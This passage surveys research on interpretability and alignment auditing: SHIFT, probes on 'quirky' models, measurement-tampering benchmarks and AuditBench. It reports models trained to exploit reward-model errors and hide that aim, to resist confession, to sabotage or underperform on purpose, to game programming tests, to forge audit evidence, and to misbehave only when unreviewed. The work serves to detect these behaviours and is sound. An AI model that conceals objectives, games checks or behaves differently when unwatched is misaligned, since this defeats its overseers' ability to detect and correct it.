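1. Estimate how much each internal feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep those with the largest effects. This left 67.
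2. Have a person look at the texts on which each one is most active and the words it makes more probable, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones by setting their activity to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the last layer on the same ambiguous biographies.

The effect in step 1 is the change in some measure $m$ of the output when an internal feature is switched off:

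$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

Switching off tens of thousands of internal features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each feature's effect from the slope of $m$. A single slope can give a poor estimate. Suppose the output is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$ and $f$ is 4. Switching $f$ off lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.50, a fall of 0.48. But the slope at 4 is only 0.018, which gives an estimated fall of 0.07. The researchers instead averaged the slopes at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, which gives an estimated fall of 0.53 in this example.

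Some of the 67 features were easy to interpret. One was active on female names. Another had no clear pattern of activity but made words such as "himself", "beard" and "bald" more probable. A third was active on "nurse" and "nursing" and was relevant to the task.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set for Pythia-70M and for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model about thirty times larger on which the team later repeated the experiment.

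| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant internal features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Off, and last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, both classifiers did as well as if they had learned from balanced data. The retraining used the original biographies, in which gender still perfectly predicted the label, so the classifiers could have learned to rely on it again. They did not, which suggests that switching off the internal features had removed most of the usable information about gender. Switching off the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The researchers also tried the method on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially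 none of them.

By the same arithmetic, the corrected Pythia classifier was right about roughly 95 per cent of male professors and female nurses, down from 99. A developer choosing between the two classifiers by held-out score would have kept the one that relied on gender.

### Did the task need any of this?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique of the experiment, reports the results of simply deleting gendered words from the biographies. A Pythia probe trained on biographies without pronouns and gendered titles was 93.7 per cent accurate for profession on balanced data when it used an earlier layer than the original experiment, and 86.5 per cent accurate at the original layer.

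The critique also reports results for switching off only some of the 55 internal features. Ten of them come directly after the embedding, the model's first step, which gives each token its numbers regardless of context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy, nearly as much as switching off all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 per cent, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 58.5 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent when only the ten were switched off. So SHIFT may have worked here largely by removing particular words.

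A commenter on the critique accepts that deletion matches SHIFT on this task, and that SHIFT might fail wherever deletion would. But the commenter points out that deletion requires somebody to know that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal a correlation nobody has noticed. That is its main attraction for an overseer worried about unseen factors. The experiment did not really test this ability, because the people who judged the 67 internal features had built the dataset and knew that it confounded profession with gender. A better test would give the features to someone unaware of the confound.

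Later work has used larger models and harder data. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether switching off internal features of Gemma-2-9B could reduce its demographic stereotypes without damaging its ability to recognise demographic groups. It could, but the best way to choose the features depended on the stereotype. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked for stereotypes about race, gender and profession, while choosing features whose activity correlated with the group worked better for stereotypes about education.

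Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied a related technique to multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue. Marks reports that it also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code still learned to write it, but they were up to ten times less misaligned than after ordinary training. According to the critique of SHIFT, this follow-up work is promising but still uses fairly artificial tasks, and nobody had yet tried to separate concepts as close as "what the user wants" and "what looks good to the user".

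### How anyone knows what an internal feature means

Interpreting a network's internal features is meant to go beyond inputs and outputs, but researchers still interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. Two interpretations that link the feature to different properties can therefore both fit all the available data, just as two models that rely on different properties can agree on all of it.

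Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish must choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine "el". Suppose that in the available data all doctors are male and all males are doctors, and that a neuron is active whenever the model writes "el". If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the model is expressing the person's gender. The data fit both interpretations, so the investigator needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job to tell them apart.

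SHIFT may have had help of this kind. The researchers interpreted the internal features using The Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably mentions some male nurses and female professors. Such text could separate gender from profession even though it did not consist of labelled biographies. The experiment was therefore arguably closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one.

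Marks replies that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough. An internal feature that is active only on "she" and "her" is easy to recognise in those biographies. It might respond to feminine pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be strange.

This reply should work for gender. The classifier gives one answer per biography, and "female" and "nurse" always occur together across biographies. But an internal feature has a separate value for every token, and "she" and "nurse" are different tokens, so even ambiguous data can show which of the two the feature responds to. The reply is weaker when the two properties have no separate words. Marks acknowledges that larger models and subtler behaviours could make it harder to rule out competing interpretations.

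Truth is the hardest example. Suppose one classifier judges whether statements are true and another judges whether clever people would think them true. Marks expects SHIFT to fail here at the second step. The first classifier may rely on an internal feature for "true" and the second on one for "true according to clever people". Among statements that people can check, both features would be active on the same ones. The investigator would then have to tell the two features apart, which is as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

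One response is to look at the rest of the computation. If a model chose its answer partly by estimating how clever the questioner was, that would be suspicious even if nobody could interpret its feature for truth. Marks also proposes interpreting an internal feature by how it interacts with other features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes an automatically generated catalogue of thousands of such interactions, but its quality and its usefulness for this problem are uncertain.

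### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Experiments can partly answer whether a probe for truth would follow the truth or something that usually agrees with it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Each of the 96 resulting models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for sums was to accept a result only if its first digit was one too high.

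The researchers then trained probes to predict the answer on Alice's prompts. On those prompts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe could learn either, just as the reporter in the vault problem could learn either to translate or to simulate. Bob's prompts can show which one a probe learned, because the two differ there.

To compare datasets, they calculated how much of the possible improvement in AUC a probe achieved:

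$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them on Bob's prompts. In a harder test, with probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method recovered 75 per cent. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUC of about 0.79. This is far better than the model's own answers to Bob, but the probe still scored a false example above a true one about one time in five.

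Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth in both contexts, while those on later layers generalised less predictably. An investigator has to choose a layer without seeing Bob's true answers, so the team used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 per cent of the best layer's improvement over chance on data like the probe's training data.

Results also varied by subject. The method with the best average result recovered 92 per cent of the gap on one dataset but only 40 per cent on science questions. Methods that learn without labels did worse. One of them, contrast-consistent search, recovered 54 per cent. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. This condition is a weak guide to truth in principle, since a person's mistaken beliefs can satisfy it just as well.

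The team also tried to detect when an answer was untrustworthy, without working out the right one. They collected the probe scores from all layers into one list $x$, calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of such lists on Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual a new list was:

$$\sqrt{(x - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

With a single layer, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although the researchers built it without any examples of Bob.

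*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a language model with a different, recurrent design. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again reached an AUC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones, but the detector did slightly worse than before.

These results are encouraging, but the models were easier cases than the vault. Fine-tuning rewarded them for the truth on Alice's prompts, which favoured continuing to compute it. Bob's errors also followed one simple rule per dataset, and his name appeared in every prompt the model would get wrong. A model trained to match human judgement would have no such marker in its prompts, and the alternative to relying on the truth would be relying on a detailed model of what people believe.

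### Tampering with the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened, but can all be wrong at once. In the simplest dataset, a small-scale version of the vault, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run several commands, and three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

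In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and print the description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a *fake positive*.

| Example | Measurements | Diamond in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Real positive | All positive | Yes |
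| Fake positive | All positive | No |
| Ordinary theft | All negative | No |

A detector's developer gets 5,000 *trusted* programs, whose simple commands cannot falsify the measurements, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones that may include tampering. A tenth of the untrusted programs are fake positives, but the developer does not know which. This is the relaxed version of Marks's problem, because "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" are either both true or both false for each trusted program. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

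In another dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit, and predicts what an auditor would find by phoning the bank, checking its website and reviewing the transactions. In some stories the system forges the evidence instead of earning the money. The researchers also included stories in which the system really earns its profit by hacking or forgery, so that a detector cannot succeed just by looking for suspicious behaviour.

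The techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. ACE later did well on a benchmark of this kind without anyone having to interpret the network.

Marks considers measurement tampering a good target for methods that examine a network's internals. A classifier that predicts the camera's reading has to represent the camera on every input, while one that tracks the diamond may not need to. An investigator would then only have to find out whether the output depended on something to do with cameras, without having to interpret "true". That seems much easier, but it might not be conclusive, because a camera is normally good evidence about a diamond and a sound classifier could also use it.

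### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Two large tests in 2025 found that classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features relied on incidental patterns and did poorly on new kinds of data. This is evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model actually uses.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods improved results. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful gain when examples were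 scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

The researchers also tested eight datasets in which the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better there too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", which a single internal feature did almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text but too broad, and an English test set could not have shown this.

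At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had similar results with a task closer to practical use. They trained probes to recognise harmful user requests, then tested them on new datasets and new *jailbreaks*, phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe did significantly worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

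These comparisons don't settle which tool is better for finding shortcuts. A probe needs labels for the right concept, but in Marks's problem the available labels fit two concepts equally well. An autoencoder provides a list of candidates without anyone having to name them first. Both teams found this useful for inspecting data. The DeepMind team found that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. In a dataset Kantamneni and colleagues had for distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, the internal feature that separated the two was active mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

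Even here, simpler methods could give the same result. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. The autoencoder's practical advantage is that it breaks the classifier's behaviour into several parts that already have descriptions, whereas a probe gives only one direction. But the descriptions can be wrong. One internal feature that was active on Italian topics had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

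### When an interpretation counts as a test

Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that a good account of how a model works should count as part of its evaluation, alongside scores on its outputs, because it could reveal a faulty method behind right answers. They require an interpretation to be *falsifiable*, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong; *reproducible*, meaning that it holds on other runs and other kinds of input; and *predictive*, meaning that it identifies inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has seen it fail.

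By their account, much current work does not meet these conditions. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may each seem to explain the same behaviour. In one case they cite, researchers used chat data to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, but it did not work on ordinary web text.

SHIFT meets this standard fairly well. If a classifier relies on 55 gender-related internal features, switching them off should make it more accurate at predicting profession on balanced data, and that prediction could have failed. The "living room" feature failed the second condition when the text was in French.

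Prediction also matters for persuading other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will convince others only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. For example, internal reasoning that looks malign would be much more convincing if it also predicted what the model did next.

Such a check would be easy for the profession classifier. Given its gender features, the classifier should mistake male nurses for professors, and a handful of male nurses' biographies would confirm this. In the hard version of Marks's problem, the investigator has no such biographies, so the prediction would remain untested until the classifier was put to use on one.

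## How well audits find a hidden behaviour nobody has named

The people who interpreted the profession classifier's internal features already knew that gender was the problem. In an *auditing game*, by contrast, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can measure how often investigations succeed.

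### A model that exploits its grader's errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed such games to test audits. Their model had learned to exploit the errors of a *reward model*, a program that stands in for human raters during training, and to hide this.

Researchers can plant an aim like this with documents about a fictional world. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description of one such world, in which an Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry favour things users dislike, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. These reward models also give very low scores to answers that attribute a model's habits to flawed training, so for a model that pursues high scores, hiding that aim is part of pursuing it.

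Four human teams investigated Marks's model, and three found the hidden objective. But a team can attempt the audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and four teams are too few to show which tools help. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes a version in which AI agents replace the people. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. In one example, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by testing the model. These rates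 may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this audit while developing them.

Researchers told a different agent which behaviour to look for, and it wrote a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The two tasks involved different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that thinking of the behaviour is much harder than measuring it.

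### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 displayed it. The other half learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, and this training was more effective for half of them.

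The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model for a fixed length of time and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
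| Replies with a supplied opening, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods, with prompts the investigator writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Replies with the activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompt-generating tools reached 15 in 16.

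The overall figure of 58.0 per cent combines very different results from the two halves of the benchmark. On models trained on documents, plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs, or 82.6 per cent after the more effective training against confession. Since the benchmark has equal numbers of models trained on documents and on conversations, the method must have succeeded in about 31 per cent of runs on the latter. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the more effective training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

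A likely reason is that a model trained on documents that describe the behaviour can produce similar text when it continues plain text. The investigator would then be reading a description of the behaviour, not observing it. A network that learned to recognise hospitals from X-rays has no such description to reproduce.

The benchmark also can't show how often an investigator would raise a false alarm, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. The test also included only two benign models, so an audit that wrongly flags half of such models would still have a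 25 per cent chance of clearing both.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's results. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two thirds of runs, it never tried the method that required it to write its own text for the model to continue. When it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The generated prompts helped largely because the investigator didn't have to write this text itself.

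Other tools distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked. With ordinary chat, it identified the models that cared strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had summaries from the automated tester, the number fell to 37. Those summaries came mostly from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, and after reading them the investigator asked about a third as many questions of its own. Many of those questions concerned ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Shifting the activations towards honesty was more harmful, because it often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have.

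Investigators also failed to interpret evidence they already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

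A tool's developers can easily overlook how hard it is to find a hidden behaviour from the tool's output. They know which behaviour was planted, so they only have to check whether the output points to it, while an investigator has to pick the right hypothesis from a very large number. Similarly, a heat map or a list of internal features can look convincing once somebody has explained the shortcut, but may be much harder to interpret beforehand. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find the hidden behaviour more often.

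### Training a model to describe what it learned

Another approach is to train a model to report its own hidden behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic when a message began with a secret code. They then trained one small addition to the weights, an *adapter*, that works with all the copies. If $M_i$ is a copy, $y_i$ is its topic and $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?", training chooses the adapter $A$ that minimises

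$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

The adapter makes each copy more likely to name its own topic. The researchers tested it on 100 copies that were not part of its training. With the adapter, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for the same question without it.

The topic adapter did not transfer to a different kind of behaviour. It scored 1.25 on copies that had learned about a news event instead. A separate adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, just as finding the password that makes a program print "yes" is harder than seeing that the program can print it. This is a serious gap for an overseer, because the trigger is the input that would make the model visibly misbehave.

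Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained their adapter on hundreds of models with a much wider range of behaviours. An investigator using it succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench runs. The paper reports 53 per cent for the best rival tool, but that figure is 58.0 per cent in the current version of AuditBench, for which Sheshadri's team retrained some models and repeated every experiment. The adapter's lead is therefore uncertain.

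The adapter also reports behaviours that a model does not have. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0 per cent of its answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8 per cent on similar models without it. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, a single such answer would raise the probability that a given model does so from 10 per cent to only about 19 per cent.

On a replica of Marks's model, 100 questions brought out 16 of 52 planted habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But none of the model's answers revealed the aim that connected the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

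These adapters need many fine-tuned models to learn from, and they can memorise the ones they have. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create extra examples by averaging the weights of two models:

$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same original can usually be combined in this way, and the result shows some of both behaviours. If one model flatters and the other invents citations, the adapter learns to report both from the average.

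On a smaller version of AuditBench, averaging the two models raised the share of answers that named the planted behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31 per cent. This implies a rise from roughly 15 per cent to 20 per cent, so most answers still missed the behaviour. The gain was only 0.36 points for models trained on documents and then trained more effectively not to confess. Averaging cannot create a behaviour that neither model has. Boëlle and colleagues expect larger changes in training, such as a switch to reinforcement learning, to remain difficult.

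*LoRAcles* (2026) presents a separate model that takes the fine-tuned weights as input. It had some success describing triggers defined by meaning, which no earlier tool had managed. It too tends to report behaviours that don't exist, and it detects only the most prominent changes.

### Does internal evidence have to show up in behaviour?

Redwood Research argues that evidence from a model's internals persuades people only when the model's behaviour backs it up. If an adapter or a probe indicated that a model was deceptive, but nobody had seen it do anything wrong, then on this view the finding would probably not lead to a drastic step such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. The best use of internal evidence would be to find an input on which the model misbehaves in a way that people can judge for themselves. Such evidence could also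 justify less drastic precautions by people who trust the method, or trigger a commitment that a company had made in advance.

The essay gives no data for this prediction about people, but the prediction fits how the successful audits went. The bottled-water hypothesis came from the network's internals, but the agent confirmed it from the model's answers.

In the hardest cases, though, a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it has a hidden fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of models. Only one model in each pair had a fault, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers, and it appeared only when the model's instructions said nobody would review its replies. The researchers tried ten established ways of bringing out hidden behaviour, with 100 answers from each model, and could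 not tell the models in a pair apart.

They then fine-tuned both models in each pair on open examples of the fault, letting only a small random fraction of the weights change. A model that already has the fault somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. With 5 per cent of the weights free to change, the model with the hidden fault showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. When too many weights could change, both models learned the fault and the difference shrank.

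The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only a very large search had found prompts that make it do so. After fine-tuning with 5 per cent of the adapter's weights, the model showed this fault 64 per cent as strongly as after full fine-tuning. The figure was zero for two faults the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

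Training a model on examples of a fault produces behaviour that anyone can read, but it is the behaviour of an altered model. Redwood Research warns that enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned, and this kind of training is an obvious way to do that. The evidence is therefore the comparison with a control, which is harder to explain to a sceptic than a transcript of the original model misbehaving.

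One view concerns what persuades people and the other what can be detected, so they conflict less than they seem to. An overseer should use internal evidence to look for a revealing input, which will often settle the matter. If nobody can construct such an input, or if people would misjudge the output, the overseer may have only internal evidence. Redwood's argument implies that people might then ignore a correct warning, but it gives the overseer no reason to do so when deciding whether to use the model.

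### How far planted behaviours resemble shortcuts

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected 14 AuditBench models' replies to ordinary chat prompts. The share of replies that showed the planted behaviour ranged from about 0.01 per cent to over 80 per cent, depending on the behaviour. A few replies are enough to see a behaviour that appears in 80 per cent of them, but it takes about 30,000 random replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one that appears in 0.01 per cent. A well-chosen question could reveal it much sooner. If a shortcut always agrees with the intended feature in the training distribution, replies to inputs from that distribution cannot reveal it, however many are collected.

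A planted behaviour is also easier to recognise than a shortcut nobody planted. A reply that defends the dignity of a cardboard box is odd in itself, but a pneumonia model that relies on which hospital an X-ray came from still gives ordinary diagnoses, and its errors look like any other model's.

The way researchers plant behaviours may also help the auditor. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of what a network represents, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Planting also makes the task easier for adapters, which learn to report how a model differs from a known original. When Shenoy and colleagues put the planted behaviour into the original model before training the adapter, the share of answers that reported it fell from 22–26 per cent to 8–10 per cent. A shortcut learned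 during a model's main training would also be in the original model.

The planted models are harder to audit in one respect, because they were trained to resist questions and ordinary shortcuts are not. This difference matters less because most of the AuditBench models that learned from conversations did not reliably describe their behaviour even before that training. Shortcuts are also learned from examples rather than from documents about the model, so the success rate of about 31 per cent on the models that learned from conversations is a better guide than the overall 58.0 per cent. Even 31 per cent is probably too optimistic for a shortcut that has never affected an output. The games also provide little evidence about a model that recognises an audit and behaves well for its duration because, as Prasanna and colleagues note, no existing test model does this reliably.

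AuditBench contained one fault that nobody had planted. Some models did not stop at the end of their reply and went on to write the user's next message. The researchers found the fault when they had a language model screen 11,060 transcripts of investigations for anything unintended, and it appeared in 20.3 per cent of them. The cause was a mistake in the data for the more effective training against confession, where an average of 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The screen also flagged other oddities, but none reappeared reliably in about 17,000 further samples, so it confirmed only this one, common fault.
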